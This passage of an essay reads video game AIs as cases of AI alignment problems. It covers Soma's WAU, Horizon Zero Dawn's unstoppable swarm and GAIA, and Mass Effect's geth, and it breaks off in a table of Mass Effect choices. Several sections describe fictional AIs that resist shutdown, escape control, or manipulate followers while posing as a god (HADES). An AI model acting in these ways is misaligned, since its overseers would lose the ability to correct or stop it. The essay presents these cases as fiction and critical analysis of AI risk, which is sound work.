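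Critics have also linked capitalism to the act of playing. In *Frank Lantz*, a Y Combinator interview, Lantz describes games as a space apart from the ordinary world, where people solve problems for their own sake. Mullally's *Wasting Time* compares idle games with Marxist accounts of free time, separate from accumulation, as something to hope for. *Universal Paperclips* fits neither idea well, because its players spend their free time accumulating.

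The capitalism reading is most useful for filling gaps in the game's account of AI. Players never learn why anyone built the machine or why its supervisors keep giving it more power, and the pursuit of profit would explain both. The filmmaker Alberto Roldán seems to have noticed this while working on a script for a film of the game. In a New Yorker passage quoted in the comments on Jayson_Virissimo's *The Unexpected Philosophical Depths of the Clicker Game Universal Paperclips* (2019), he says the film needs people in it and that the supervisors who accept the machine's ever larger gifts are easy to recognise. He would make them very rich technology executives who are "not super interested in questioning the thing that has enriched them".

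## Soma's WAU and the order to keep people alive

*Soma*, a horror game that the Swedish studio Frictional Games released in 2015, has an AI whose goal is to keep people alive. Most people would happily give an AI that goal, unlike the goal of the AI in *Universal Paperclips*, which nobody would defend.

The game takes place in 2104 on PATHOS-II, a group of undersea sites in the North Atlantic. A comet killed everything on the surface the year before, leaving the crew as the last people on Earth. The WAU, or Warden Unit, is the AI that runs the station. It works through structure gel, a black fluid that repairs machines and has a similar effect on bodies.

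Simon Jarrett, the player character, sits down for a brain scan in Toronto in 2015 and wakes up on PATHOS-II. He meets Catherine Chun, an engineer who now exists only as a brain scan running on a chip, and agrees to help her launch the ARK. The ARK is a small satellite containing a simulated world where scans of the crew can go on living. Simon has no weapons, so the player has to hide from or outrun the creatures that the gel has produced.

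### How the order went wrong

Before the comet, Johan Ross, the scientist in charge of the WAU, recorded that he had persuaded a colleague to turn off all external control systems, making the WAU "our de facto caretaker". The log appears in elaine_benes's *Timeline of events in SOMA* (2015), which was compiled by players. As on Citadel Station, a human removed the restraints before anything went wrong. Ross was pleased at first, writing in the same log that the WAU was "exceeding expectations".

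While the crew were healthy, nobody had to define a living person for the WAU. After the comet hit, no help could come from the surface, food ran out at one of the deepest sites, and people began to die. The WAU could no longer keep everyone well, so it had to work to a lower standard. Within days of the impact, Ross noted that it was still running the climate and life support but was "redefining its protocol".

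Ross could mean that the WAU changed its goal, which Bostrom argues a capable machine would resist, or that it kept the goal but changed its view of what would meet it. Thomas Grip, the game's creative director, describes something like the second in Kotaku's *Some players are rooting for the bad guy as humanity’s last hope*. He imagines the WAU reasoning, "I guess keep all these people breathing and thinking. That's enough!" If people also need happiness, it can inject them with drugs. On this account, the WAU is a case of outer misalignment, because its makers' order left out most of what they wanted.

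The paperclip maximizer partly inspired the WAU, according to Kotaku, but the WAU doesn't clearly maximize anything. If its goal were to have as many living people as possible, it could run the same scan in every machine on the station. Its goal seems to be only to avoid losing anyone, which is more modest but still ends badly.

### What the WAU counts as alive

The least strange results are people on a kind of life support. Amy Azzaro, a technician, was badly hurt or killed while trying to leave one of the sites. Simon finds her fused to one of the WAU's growths, which keeps her alive. At another site, Theta, survivors lie in a trance, unaware of where they are. According to SOMA Wiki, Terry Akers, a crewman who went mad after swallowing large amounts of gel, attacked the site because he wanted to "tuck them in".

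The WAU also revives the dead. At a site called Tau, two men whose bodies it restarted lie in their beds, unable to move. The crew's experiments suggest that revival may bring back little. Scientists put gel on a dead mouse and placed it with a living one. The revived mouse seemed apathetic for 15 minutes. Then it killed the living mouse, and half an hour later it stopped moving. A second mouse, treated with a different form of the gel, behaved like a sleepwalker.

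The WAU also runs copies of human minds in robots. The crew used "pilot seats" to operate robots from a distance, and the WAU altered the seats to copy the brain of whoever sat down. One copy, Carl Semken, insists that he is human. Another, Robin Bass, thinks she has reached the ARK and can't understand why nobody else is there. Simon is the WAU's most successful attempt. The original Simon died in 2015, soon after his scan, and the WAU put a copy of him on a chip inside the corpse of a crew member, Imogen Reed.

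"Where is the line drawn for what is human and what is not?" Ross asks in a late log. Stricter definitions of life would stop the WAU from doing these things, but each would also leave out people whom it ought to protect:

| What the WAU keeps going | A definition that would rule it out | Who else it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Amy on her growth | A living person can survive without a machine | Hospital patients on ventilators |
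| The sleepers at Theta | A living person is aware of the real world | Coma patients who may wake, and everyone on the ARK |
| The dead men at Tau | Nobody who has died can count as alive again | People whose hearts doctors have restarted |
| Carl in a robot | A living person has a human body | Catherine, and everyone on the ARK |
| Robin, who thinks she is on the ARK | A person knows what and where they are | People with delusions, and Simon when he first wakes |
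| Simon | A copy of a person is not a person | Catherine, and everyone on the ARK |

Frictional had real cases like these in mind. The studio's 2015 PlayStation Blog post, *The complex philosophical conundrums fueling PS4 sci-fi horror SOMA*, mentions patients who seemed comatose but were aware for years. It also describes anosognosia, in which a stroke patient with a paralysed arm sincerely denies the paralysis and makes excuses for not moving the arm. A machine that protected only people who perceive their own bodies accurately would not protect people with anosognosia.

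The definitions also leave out what a person wants. If the WAU were ordered to preserve only people who want to be preserved, it could release anyone who asked to die. But Carl doesn't ask, because he thinks he is a healthy man, and someone the WAU has drugged into happiness wouldn't ask either. Some of the crew killed themselves around the time of their ARK scans. One of them, Mark Sarang, believed in what he called "continuity", roughly the idea that a person carries on as the copy if the original dies right after the scan. A WAU that followed people's wishes would have to decide whether to let someone die because of a mistaken belief about what copying does.

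Even the word "people" in the order is ambiguous, since it could mean each person or humanity as a whole. In January 2104 the WAU overloaded the implants of the crew at Omicron, and their heads exploded. Most of the remaining humans died. SOMA Wiki leaves open whether this was deliberate or a side effect of the WAU's efforts to revive Ross, who was already dead. Kotaku quotes a defender of the WAU who says it had to stop people who were planning to destroy it and all the minds it stored. If so, the WAU was protecting humanity at the expense of individuals, and an order to protect each person would have forbidden the killings. The Reapers in *Mass Effect* go much further and count a civilisation as preserved after they have harvested it.

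### Why the WAU never speaks

Unlike SHODAN and GLaDOS, who constantly explain themselves, the WAU never speaks to Simon. Akers hears it tell him that he doesn't need eyes, but he is psychotic at the time. Frictional's post on PlayStation Blog suggests a reason for the silence. It says people usually imagine AI as something like HAL, "a talking machine that understands human wishes", but a machine can be dangerous without resembling that. Its example is a self-driving car that must choose between its passenger and four people in another car.

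The WAU's silence also suits how the studio tells stories. In Frictional Games' *Q&A with Frictional writer Ian Thomas*, Thomas says a writer should leave gaps and let players decide what connects the pieces. He credits Mikael Hedberg, the main writer, with keeping those pieces consistent. Players have to infer the WAU's aims from what it has done, and they disagree. SOMA Wiki says it can't "think", while some players think it has a long-term plan for humanity. A speech from the WAU would probably have settled the matter and given players less reason to look closely at the bodies.

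### Simon makes the same decisions

Simon spends the first part of the game believing that he is human, as Carl does. By the time players learn that he is a scan in a dead body, they have been playing for hours as one of the WAU's creations and have probably used its growths to heal. According to TV Tropes, one of the game's secrets is only for players who finish without using any of these growths. Players who find the WAU's work disgusting therefore usually depend on it to stay alive, and those who think that a scan in a dead body is not a person have to accept that this applies to the character they are playing.

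Simon also has to decide what counts as alive, and whenever he needs something, he has a reason to use a strict definition. To restore power early in the game, the player has to interfere with Carl's power supply, and can either shut him down or leave him running in pain. Critical Video Game Studies points out that this differs from most of the game's dilemmas because the player makes Carl worse off, whereas the others Simon meets were already trapped. Game Developer describes another scene in which the player needs a part from a robot that wanders about talking happily to itself, and has to beat the robot until it breaks.

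The scene with Brandon Wan is harder to excuse. Brandon is dead, but Simon and Catherine need a security code that he knew, so they run his scan in a simulation and question him. When he becomes suspicious or panics, they shut him down, change the setting and restart him with no memory of the last attempt. TV Tropes adds that Catherine needlessly tells him he is only a simulation before turning him off.

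Simon and Catherine have killed several people for one code if each run of a scan is a person. If not, they have done nothing wrong, but the ARK will carry only recordings into space and save nobody. Players who want to believe in the ARK therefore can't easily dismiss what they did to Brandon. The WAU, as its defenders describe it, is more consistent because it treats every running copy as a separate human and almost never shuts one down.

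Near the end, at Tau, Simon finds Sarah Lindwall, who has been guarding the ARK. She is the last living human, and she asks him to turn off her life support. Doing so ends humanity in the ordinary biological sense, which is the worst possible result under the WAU's order. Refusing leaves her alone at the bottom of the sea against her will. Many players will think that agreeing is kinder, but the WAU's order doesn't allow letting someone die out of kindness.

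Players carry out such decisions with the same actions they use for everything else. Thomas says Frictional makes opening a door or turning a crank feel like a physical movement to bring the player closer to the character. Frictional Games (2017) also warned that when a choice about who lives and who dies arises from a game's simulation, the player may be thinking about something else at that moment. The studio recommends a middle ground between this and spelling out the options, in which designers set up the situation in advance so they can signpost it properly, but build it from mechanics the player already knows. This is a sensible approach for *Soma*, because the act of switching off a person should feel uncomfortably similar to operating a machine.

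### Whether to poison the WAU

The WAU has revived Ross, who now wants to destroy it. He leads Simon to its core, a huge growth like a heart, and explains that the gel in Simon's diving suit is a poisoned strain. Simon can put his arm into the core and kill it, or walk away. If he kills it, Ross tries to kill him too, so that the WAU can't learn from his immunity to the poison. One of the WAU's sea creatures kills Ross first.

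The best argument for poisoning the WAU is that nobody can correct it any more. It misread its order when there were still experts on the station to argue with, and after Simon leaves, no one will be able to stop it. It may go on making things like Carl for centuries. A commenter on *SOMA EP16*, a post on Shamus Young's blog, adds that nobody knows what the WAU is aiming at, so even people who think the end justifies the means can't be sure this end is good.

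The case for sparing the WAU is that it is learning. The timeline records a failed attempt to run its program on a pilot seat on 9 May 2103. Exactly a year later, in the same seat, the WAU made Simon, who is sane, mobile and able to make friends. Another commenter on Shamus Young's blog argues that because the WAU can revive the dead, it has time to improve by trial and error. The ARK holds a few dozen people at most and nobody can repair it, while the WAU has a whole planet to work with. One of Kotaku's readers suggested launching the ARK and leaving the WAU to keep experimenting.

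That last idea is attractive because humanity would no longer depend on the WAU. But the WAU's failed creations can suffer, and the argument from Simon assumes that it knows he is a success. Its defenders praise it for never turning off a copy, however mad or crippled. That could be kindness, or the WAU may be unable to distinguish Simon from a failure like Carl. If both satisfy its order equally well, it has no reason to make more people like Simon. Given what players know by this point, poisoning the WAU seems the better choice, though it is also the one they can't undo.

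Grip hadn't expected anyone to side with the WAU. He told Kotaku that he had never held that view, but he called the argument for it "pretty good."

### No points for mercy

Neither choice changes the ending. The ARK launches, and one copy of Simon wakes up in its sunny simulated world while another remains in the dark on the sea floor. The game also doesn't score kindness or cruelty, including how the player treats Carl, Brandon or Lindwall.

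Grip told Game Developer that the choices were meant to make players focus on the themes, not "to provide a sprawling, branching narrative". He thinks people have a defence mechanism that makes them move on quickly from anything troubling, and a choice forces them to stop. The article adds that if the game had judged players, they could have relaxed, because someone else would have done the thinking. A reward would also have given them a reason to choose that had nothing to do with Lindwall. In *System Shock 2*, players who defy SHODAN lose cyber modules, so the decision is partly about upgrades.

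Players never find out, however, whether they were right about the WAU, because the game doesn't show it improving or getting worse if they spare it. *Soma* is therefore good at making people notice how hard the order is to write, but it doesn't show what happens when people leave a misaligned machine running.

### The coin toss

Many people remember *Soma* for a different problem, the copying of minds. At Omicron, Simon needs a body that can survive deeper water, so Catherine copies him into one. He wakes up in the new body and then hears the old Simon, who is still in the chair and soon asks why nothing happened. The player has to choose whether to kill the old Simon or leave him there. Both the original and the copy wake up, but Simon comes to think of copying as a coin toss that decides which one he will be. As Ambigaming Corner's *completely waud a case for life in the matrix* (2021)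 puts it, "there are two (or more) separate beings with a common ancestor". Simon still expects to wake up on the ARK, and is furious with Catherine when he finds himself left behind.

Tampere University's *The Ending of SOMA* treats this coin toss as the core of the game and the WAU mostly as background, a machine gone rogue. Calixto's *It's Always Heads* (2024) calls Simon's first, painless brain scan the second most harrowing moment in the game. Sawa's *Fragmented Minds* (2026) also focuses mainly on identity, and places the game between transhumanist hopes of enhancing people and posthumanist criticism of those hopes.

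Someone interested in AI could fairly complain that Soma gives too much attention to copying minds and too little to the WAU. The WAU has no scene as shocking as the one with two Simons, and players can finish the game thinking of it only as the thing that made the monsters. Frictional seems to have planned this emphasis. In PlayStation Blog's *Soma Brings Chilling Sci-fi to PS4 Today*, the studio says the project began with the idea of letting players take part in thought experiments, particularly ones about consciousness.

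Even so, some critics did write about the WAU. Critical Video Game Studies' *horror as the machine* compares it to a spaceship in *Doctor Who* that is ordered to make repairs by any means and harvests its crew for parts. Both machines do what people asked for, but not quite what they wanted. Aarhus University's *SOMA* reads the WAU as trying to keep humans in their physical form, while the crew want to turn themselves into data. This reading fits Amy and the sleepers, but not Carl or Simon. The ARK itself uses a scanning method that Catherine learned by taking apart one of the WAU's machines.

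The two subjects are also harder to separate than the complaint suggests. Whether the WAU has saved anyone by running Carl in a robot depends on whether a copied mind is a person, and players face the same question when they decide what to do with the old Simon. The game's treatment of people like Amy does get overshadowed. Her case involves no copy, and the WAU keeps her alive in a state she never chose. Still, keen players have argued about the WAU at length. According to Kotaku, the most heated discussion on the game's Reddit forum was about whether it was humanity's best hope. People who post there are unlikely to be typical, and a player who stops after the launch may remember only the Simon left in the dark.

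## Horizon Zero Dawn's self-copying war machines and the AI that rebuilds the Earth

*Soma*'s WAU goes wrong while trying to keep the last humans alive. In *Horizon Zero Dawn* (Guerrilla Games, a Dutch studio, 2017), a company has sold military robots that nobody can switch off. Scientists respond by building an AI to save humanity, assuming that everyone now living will die.

The player character, Aloy, is a hunter in the 31st century. People live in tribes among the ruins of the western United States, machines shaped like animals roam the land, and hardly anyone knows what happened to the old world. The player pieces the history together from recordings, which describe an engineering failure when put in chronological order.

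### What Faro sold

Ted Faro's company, Faro Automated Solutions, grew rich on robots that repaired the environment. An in-game biography, transcribed in Horizon Wiki's *Bio*, credits them with leading the race to solve the climate crisis in the 2040s and calls Faro the first trillionaire. The company moved into weapons at the end of that decade, and Elisabet Sobeck, the chief scientist behind the green robots, resigned in disgust.

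The flagship weapon was the Chariot line, three kinds of robot that fought together as a swarm. Scarabs were fast, Khopeshes carried the heavy guns, and the enormous Horuses built more robots of all three kinds. Twinfinite quotes holograms that advertise the robots as "peacekeeping robots", with the Horus "fabricating additional units to fill the ranks".

As Horizon Wiki and Blizzard Watch describe the line, its most dangerous features were also good selling points:

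| Feature | Why a buyer would want it | Safeguard it removed |
|---|---|---|
| The robots build more robots | The army replaces its own losses | Its size no longer depends on a factory filling orders |
| They can burn living matter as emergency fuel | An enemy can't stop them by cutting off their fuel | They don't run out of fuel while anything is alive nearby |
| They take over enemy robots | The enemy's army changes sides | Nobody can send other robots to stop them |
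| They have very strong encryption and no back door | An enemy can't hack them | Their makers can't get in either |

Faro himself insisted that the robots' software have no back door, or hidden way in. That decision was defensible in itself, because many security experts oppose back doors on the grounds that an enemy may find them too, and an enemy who found one in these robots could have disabled a whole army. His mistake was to remove the other limits at the same time. The owners could have waited for the robots to run out of fuel if they had needed the ordinary kind, and an army could have worn them down if they hadn't been able to copy themselves.

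Bostrom expected a capable machine to work out certain instrumental goals for itself, including acquiring resources and surviving. Faro's engineers built both into the swarm, so it could become dangerous without being very clever.

### Fifteen months

In late 2064, a swarm owned by the Hartz-Timor Energy Combine stopped obeying its stand-down codes, attacked the company's own staff and began copying itself faster than expected. Faro's programmers wanted to upload a repair but could not access the swarm's software. Faro had to ask for help from Sobeck, whom he had been harassing with lawsuits.

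She took a day to study the problem. The swarm was no longer under human control and now used living matter as its normal fuel. According to Horizon Wiki, she estimated that it would consume all life on Earth in 15 months. General Aaron Herres, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated 16 months at best. The right deactivation codes would shut the robots down, but Herres says in Horizon Wiki's transcript that "cracking a code set would take half a century".

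Guerrilla doesn't give a doubling time for the swarm, but a hypothetical example shows why the generals had so few options. Horizon Wiki's *Horus* puts the number of Horuses at the end in the thousands. If there were 4 at the start and 4,096 after 15 months, their number would have doubled ten times, or once every month and a half. Halfway through, there would have been only 128, about 3 per cent of the final number, and the threat might still have seemed manageable. After a year there would have been 1,024, with three-quarters of the growth still to come in the last three months.

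On the same assumptions, destroying half the swarm would give the defenders another month and a half. They would have to do this about 390 times to hold out for the fifty years needed to crack the codes.

Sobeck therefore gave up on saving anyone. She proposed a machine that would crack the codes after everyone was dead and then bring life back. To gain time to build it, the generals launched Operation Enduring Victory, which sent civilians worldwide to fight the swarm. The generals told the civilians that they were holding out for a superweapon called Zero Dawn, but no such weapon existed.

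### GAIA and the off switch

The real Project Zero Dawn was GAIA, an AI with nine subordinate functions. *Horizon Zero Dawn and Horizon Forbidden West* (Bosman and van Wieringen, 2023) lists their jobs. MINERVA breaks the swarm's codes. AETHER cleans the air, and POSEIDON cleans the water. DEMETER restores plants, ARTEMIS restores animals, and ELEUTHIA grows humans from frozen embryos. HEPHAESTUS builds the machines that do the physical work. APOLLO stores human knowledge so that the new humans can learn from their predecessors' mistakes. HADES is there in case the other functions fail.

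GAIA also cares about living things. Horizon Wiki is inconsistent about the origin of this, describing GAIA's emotions both as something Sobeck hadn't intended and as something she realised the job required. Either way, GAIA can be trusted with a task that lasts for centuries, with nobody alive to correct it, because it wants roughly what its makers wanted.

Even so, GAIA has an off switch. In the recordings, Faro suggests installing a Master Override in case GAIA goes out of control. Sobeck refuses because she doesn't think he has any right to give advice on the subject, but GAIA persuades her that he is right. Bostrom would expect most machines to resist such a device, but an AI that cares about life and knows that its makers may have made mistakes could reasonably want someone to be able to stop it.

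Sobeck didn't live to see GAIA at work. A faulty door could have revealed the site to the swarm, so she went outside to close it, knowing she couldn't come back in. Faro, by then in his own bunker and increasingly unstable, decided the old world's knowledge would corrupt the new one. He deleted APOLLO and killed the remaining scientists by letting the air out of their control room.

GAIA's plan still worked. Within about a century, MINERVA broke the codes and the swarm shut down. About a century after that, there were people again, but they knew nothing about their ancestors or the machines around them.

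### What HADES and HEPHAESTUS do alone

GAIA might have produced a world with, say, unbreathable air. HADES' task was to wipe out such a failure so that GAIA could start again, which is a sensible precaution as long as GAIA decides when to use it.

About twenty years before the game's main events, a signal from an unknown source turned all nine functions into independent AIs. HADES began erasing life even though the biosphere was healthy. It still had the same task, but GAIA no longer decided when it should act. Like the paperclip machine that takes itself apart, GAIA could serve its goal better by destroying itself, and it did so to keep the terraforming system out of HADES' control. Its last act was to order the birth of Aloy, a clone of Sobeck who could open the old facilities.

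(Bosman and van Wieringen have HADES destroying every version of the Earth that GAIA made, but PlayStation's *Horizon Zero Dawn*, an official summary of the plot, has it go wrong only after the signal.)

HADES then tried to wake the buried swarm, but it needed people to dig up the machines. It offered ancient knowledge to Sylens, a wanderer, who in exchange set up a cult among a defeated faction of the Carja tribe. HADES posed as the cult's god and had its members unearth Scarabs and Khopeshes. It manipulates people much as SHODAN does, but it doesn't want to be worshipped. It needs followers to capture a tower that can broadcast to the swarm. Aloy prevents a second extinction by stopping HADES with the Master Override, an off switch that Faro proposed after building the robots without one.

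HEPHAESTUS is a more ordinary case of conflicting interests. It builds machines to look after the land, water and air. People have forgotten what the machines are for and hunt them for useful parts, such as metal plates and cables. Once GAIA is no longer there to restrain it, HEPHAESTUS treats the hunters as a threat to its work and starts building machines that can kill them. The tribes call this change the Derangement, as if the machines had gone mad.

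APOLLO would probably have prevented much of this by teaching people that the machines kept the air breathable. By deleting APOLLO, Faro helped cause the second conflict between humans and machines, after his robots had caused the first.

*Horizon Forbidden West* (2022) explains the signal. A group of very rich people called Far Zenith had escaped the swarm by spaceship and settled near another star. They tried to copy their minds into a machine, abandoned the failed result, and eventually lost their colony to it. This AI, Nemesis, hates them, and sent the signal so that HADES would destroy the planet they might return to. The explanation is disappointing in one respect, because the swarm and HADES are frightening without bearing anyone a grudge, and the sequel makes a grudge the reason for the signal.

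### Digging up the blame

The player learns all this out of order. At first the danger seems to come from the machines, which attack people on sight, and then from HADES, a "shadow god" whose followers want Aloy dead. On the way into the ruins of Faro's headquarters, Aloy automatically receives a flattering biography of Faro, the first trillionaire. A few rooms later she watches recordings of him begging Sobeck for help, in which he seems at least as worried about his reputation as about the planet.

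The player next hears the lie that Zero Dawn was a superweapon. Aloy learns about Enduring Victory before she reaches the facility where Sobeck's team worked, so for a while the player may believe in Zero Dawn as the soldiers did. She finds out only later that machines rebuilt the world, that HADES was a safety measure, and that Faro murdered the people who could have replaced APOLLO. The swarm never speaks and gives the player nothing to hate, and as the player learns more, the machines look less guilty and Faro looks worse.

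In Forbidden West, the Quen, a tribe from across the Pacific, use old devices that can't easily read files from after the mid-2050s, so they know about Faro's green robots but not his swarm. They revere him as an ancestor and remember Sobeck as his assistant.

John Gonzalez, the narrative director, had wanted Aloy to find her Focus, the device that reads these recordings, as an adult. According to Game Developer, other developers objected to withholding a major mechanic for hours of play, and in the finished game she finds it at six. Guerrilla programmer Szczepański (2017) describes each step of a quest as "a piece of narrative" in *Building Non-linear Narratives in Horizon*, and players learn of Faro's guilt through such steps in the main quest. Many other recordings are optional, and a player who skips them may finish the game knowing that Faro was to blame but little about how the robots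 worked.

Scholars have mostly read Faro as a symbol. In *Sorry, Wrong Apocalypse*, Condis reads the game as a warning about technical fixes. Sobeck's robots repaired the climate but left alone the pursuit of profit that had damaged it, so someone was bound to turn them into weapons. Bosman and van Wieringen point out that Faro sounds like Pharaoh, whose military advantage, like Faro's, destroys him in Exodus when his chariots sink into the mud while chasing the Israelites.

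These readings are hard to reconcile with how personal the game makes the disaster. Faro is greedy and cowardly, and later a murderer, so players can easily conclude that a better man would have avoided it. But Faro's company also had customers for its swarms. An energy company owned the one that went wrong, and why it had an army gets much less attention than Faro's character. A decent chief executive with the same customers might have faced the same pressure to sell a robot that never stopped for fuel.

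### How believable the swarm is

Guerrilla began with a premise for a game rather than a theory about weapons. The game director, Mathijs de Jonge, told Kotaku that the studio knew it wanted a woman fighting machines "on a lush Earth far in the future". Gonzalez called writing the story "hands down the biggest challenge" of his career. In PlayStation Blog's *Horizon Zero Dawn*, he recalls that the green landscape and the mechanical beasts were already there when he arrived. The plot had to explain why nature was thriving, why it included robot animals, and why people had forgotten everything. It went through four major drafts, according to PlayStation Blog's *6 storytelling tricks that sets Horizon Zero Dawn’s ambitious narrative apart* (2017). As with the dead crew in *System Shock*, the scale of the disaster owes a good deal to what the game needed.

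Some of the swarm's abilities have real counterparts. By 2025 Russia and Ukraine were both using attack drones that could keep steering towards a target after jamming cut the link to the pilot. Jamming gives manufacturers a reason much like Faro's to build weapons that depend less on outside signals. Such weapons are harder for the enemy to stop, but can also be harder for their owners to call back.

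The idea of a robot that eats plants also has some basis in fact. Condis cites a 2009 press release about EATR, a planned military robot that would forage for its own fuel. After alarmed news reports, its developers promised it would run on "fuel no scarier than twigs, grass clippings and wood chips".

The swarm's ability to copy itself is unrealistic. No weapon known to be in service in 2026 builds more of itself. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems, got them from manufacturers. A Horus would have to carry inside it the means to make chips, motors and batteries, which normally come from many different factories. The forests it eats would supply energy and carbon but hardly any copper or steel, so a real runaway weapon would probably run short of parts long before it ran short of wood.

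The encryption is oddly weak. A common modern key has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. Trying them all at a billion billion guesses a second would take more than ten trillion years. If Faro had used a key like that and MINERVA could only guess, the Earth would have stayed lifeless.

The glitch is the vaguest part of the story. Most software faults make a machine stop or do something useless, but this one only stops the swarm from obeying orders and leaves it able to fight, refuel and copy itself perfectly. That can happen if the fault is confined to the part that accepts orders, but the writers don't explain it much further.

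The business decisions are more plausible than the robots. Each feature in Faro's catalogue addresses a customer complaint but removes one way of stopping the product. The US Defense Department's 2020 AI principles call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The Chariot line's design would have failed that requirement.

### Hunting the wrong machines

Players spend most of their time hunting other machines. They stalk mechanical deer, crocodiles and a Tyrannosaurus-like machine through long grass, shoot off parts and use them to make better weapons. The art director, Jan-Bart van Beek, says in PlayStation Blog's *The studio talk the creative process behind Aloy’s enemies* (2017) that the team avoided alien-looking machines because shooting them felt completely different from shooting robot dinosaurs.

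Condis objects that this swaps one threat for another that is "much more fun for players to beat up". Her main concern is climate change, which is slow and has no single villain, but the complaint applies to the swarm too. She remembers that while she was listening to a recording of a scientist despairing as the robots closed in, a group of enemies attacked and drowned out the voice.

The player fights some of Faro's robots, but never faces the growth that made the swarm unbeatable. Scarabs and Khopeshes, which the tribes call Corruptors and Deathbringers, are tough opponents, but they don't make more of themselves. The Horuses, which did the copying, lie dead across the mountains. One finally moves in *Burning Shores*, a 2023 expansion to the sequel. Guerrilla wanted the machine's design to tell the story of the end of the world, according to PlayStation Blog's *Horizon Forbidden West Burning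 Shores expansion turns one*. A human villain controls it, and the player wins by destroying its heat sinks one after another.

This is partly unavoidable, because an enemy that doubles every few weeks and can't lose would make a bad action game. Guerrilla at least let the machines win in the backstory. Other kinds of game can put copying into the rules. The probes in *Universal Paperclips* multiply during play, and in the strategy game *Grey Goo* (2015) one side is a mass of tiny machines that grows and splits into new units.

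HEPHAESTUS is a bigger missed opportunity, because the player actually hunts. Aloy's kills should give HEPHAESTUS more reason to build killer machines, which in turn give her a reason to hunt for better weapons. Nae (2020), in *Beyond Cultural Identity*, notes that the game rewards players for gathering resources and has no mechanic for the environmental damage they do. HEPHAESTUS doesn't track the player's kills either. A player who sneaks past the herds faces the same deadly machines as one who has spent sixty hours shooting machines for parts, so players hear about the arms race but can't slow it down.

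## Mass Effect's geth, Reapers and the cycle of war between makers and machines

The *Mass Effect* trilogy, which the Canadian studio BioWare released between 2007 and 2012, also contains a long conflict between people and machines, but players can end it if they prepare over two games. In the last scene, the AI behind the Reapers tells them that such wars always come back and that the machines will eventually kill everyone.

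The player controls Commander Shepard, a human soldier. Saved files carry the player's decisions from one game to the next, so a choice in the second game can affect the third.

### Servants who asked about their souls

About 300 years before the first game, the quarians, a humanlike alien species, built the geth for labour and war. The name means "servant of the people" in their language. A single geth program is roughly as clever as an animal, but programs near one another share their processing power, so a large enough group can plan and debate. Programs can also move between bodies. Trick Weekes, one of the writers, said the team wanted to avoid an AI that was "all but a human brain that happens to be in a robot".

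The quarians had built safeguards into the geth to stop them from becoming self-aware. As the quarians relied on the geth more, the network grew and became more intelligent. The safeguards' failure is believable because someone inspecting any single program would presumably have found nothing alarming.

Some geth began to ask whether they had souls. According to Mass Effect Wiki, a geth in the second game tells Shepard that others had asked before, but this was the first time the question frightened the quarians. The scholar Thomas Faller compares the geth's awakening to Descartes' "I think, therefore I am" and to *Frankenstein*. The quarians saw this awakening as a malfunction and tried to shut every geth down. The geth fought back and won. Most of the quarians died, and the rest fled their home planet, Rannoch, in a fleet of patched-up ships where their descendants still live.

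Bostrom's argument about self-preservation explains why the geth fought the quarians, but not why they let the quarian refugee fleet go and didn't attack it again. If the geth had cared only about surviving, they would have had good reason to hunt down the refugees, who were likely to come back with weapons one day.

### From targets to a crewmate

Players of the first game learn little of this. The game opens with geth attacking a human colony on the orders of Saren, a rogue agent who serves a Reaper called Sovereign. Players spend much of the game shooting geth and hear about the old war mainly from Tali, a quarian engineer in Shepard's crew. BioWare had meant to sideline the geth after the first game, but kept them because players liked them.

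In *Mass Effect 2*, Shepard can recruit Legion, a single body that runs 1,183 geth programs and calls itself "we". Legion explains that most geth want nothing to do with organic life. Those who followed Saren were a breakaway group that other geth call heretics, and they joined Sovereign because it offered them a Reaper body that all geth could live in together. An in-game report quoted on Gamicus' *Geth* estimates that the forces Shepard had been fighting, which players of the first game had reasonably taken for the whole species, made up perhaps five per cent of mainstream geth society.

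Legion tells the geth's side of the war. In *Mass Effect 3*, Shepard enters the geth's shared network and watches records of how the war began, including quarians who opposed the attack, but those records also belong to the geth. Because nothing in the trilogy contradicts them, BioWare probably meant players to believe them.

### Rewriting or destroying the heretics

Legion asks for help because the heretics have written a virus that would make all other geth agree with them. The virus introduces a tiny error. As Legion puts it, "An equation with a result of 1.33382 returns as 1.33381." This changes every conclusion built on that result, and the infected geth decide to side with the Reapers.

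Aboard the heretics' station, Legion realises that it could alter the virus and use it on the heretics instead. Shepard has to either rewrite them, so that they rejoin the other geth, or blow up the station. Legion's programs vote on the choice. According to Mass Effect Wiki, 573 favour rewriting and 571 favour destruction, while another 39 don't appear in the count. Legion leaves the decision to Shepard, who has some standing because they have fought the heretics.

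The case for rewriting the heretics is that they survive. But they reached their view by their own reasoning, however bad, and the altered virus would replace it by force, as they had planned to do to everyone else. If Bostrom is right that machines resist changes to their goals, the heretics have nearly as much to fear from rewriting as from the bomb. Someone who thinks of them as faulty software would call rewriting a repair, but that word will seem sinister to a reader who accepts the comparison some critics have made between the heretics and Indigenous peoples facing settlers.

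Young, in *Mass Effect Retrospective 21*, calls the choice between rewriting and destroying the heretic geth "the most interesting question of the entire Mass Effect series". BioWare made it less interesting by scoring it. Rewriting them earns Paragon points, which roughly reward compassion, and destroying them earns Renegade points, which reward ruthlessness. Players need high scores to unlock some persuasive lines later, so many probably chose partly for the points.

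In the third game, the geth fleet is worth 450 points towards the final war if Shepard rewrote the heretics and 150 if Shepard destroyed them. The quarian fleets are worth correspondingly less in the first case and more in the second. But destroying the heretics, the ruthless choice, makes peace with the quarians easier to reach, because the remaining geth find it harder to agree to join the Reapers and their weaker forces kill fewer quarians.

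### How to make peace on Rannoch

The quarians restart the war in *Mass Effect 3* with a surprise attack to retake their planet. According to Game Rant, this attack causes the geth to ally with the Reapers, who help them in return for control over them. Shepard and Legion destroy the Reaper sending the control signal. The quarian fleet overhead keeps firing on the now defenceless geth.

Legion wants to send all geth a piece of Reaper code that would make each of them a full intelligence in its own right, without Reaper control. Tali is afraid of what they would then do to her people. If Shepard allows the upload, the geth wipe out the quarian fleet and Tali throws herself off a cliff. If Shepard stops it, Legion attacks, Shepard kills it, and the quarians exterminate the geth. A third option, to talk the quarians into a ceasefire while the upload finishes, appears only for players who have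 met conditions across two games. Mass Effect Wiki lists three that seem to be compulsory:

- Tali and Legion must both be present, which requires a saved file from *Mass Effect 2* in which they survived.
- Shepard needs at least four bars of reputation, a score that rises over the game.
- Shepard must have completed the mission against the geth fighter squadrons.

The player also needs at least five points from the following list, which comes from the official Prima Games guide:

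| What Shepard did | Game | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed the heretic geth | *Mass Effect 2* | 2 |
| Saved Tali from exile without revealing her father's experiments on geth | *Mass Effect 2* | 2 |
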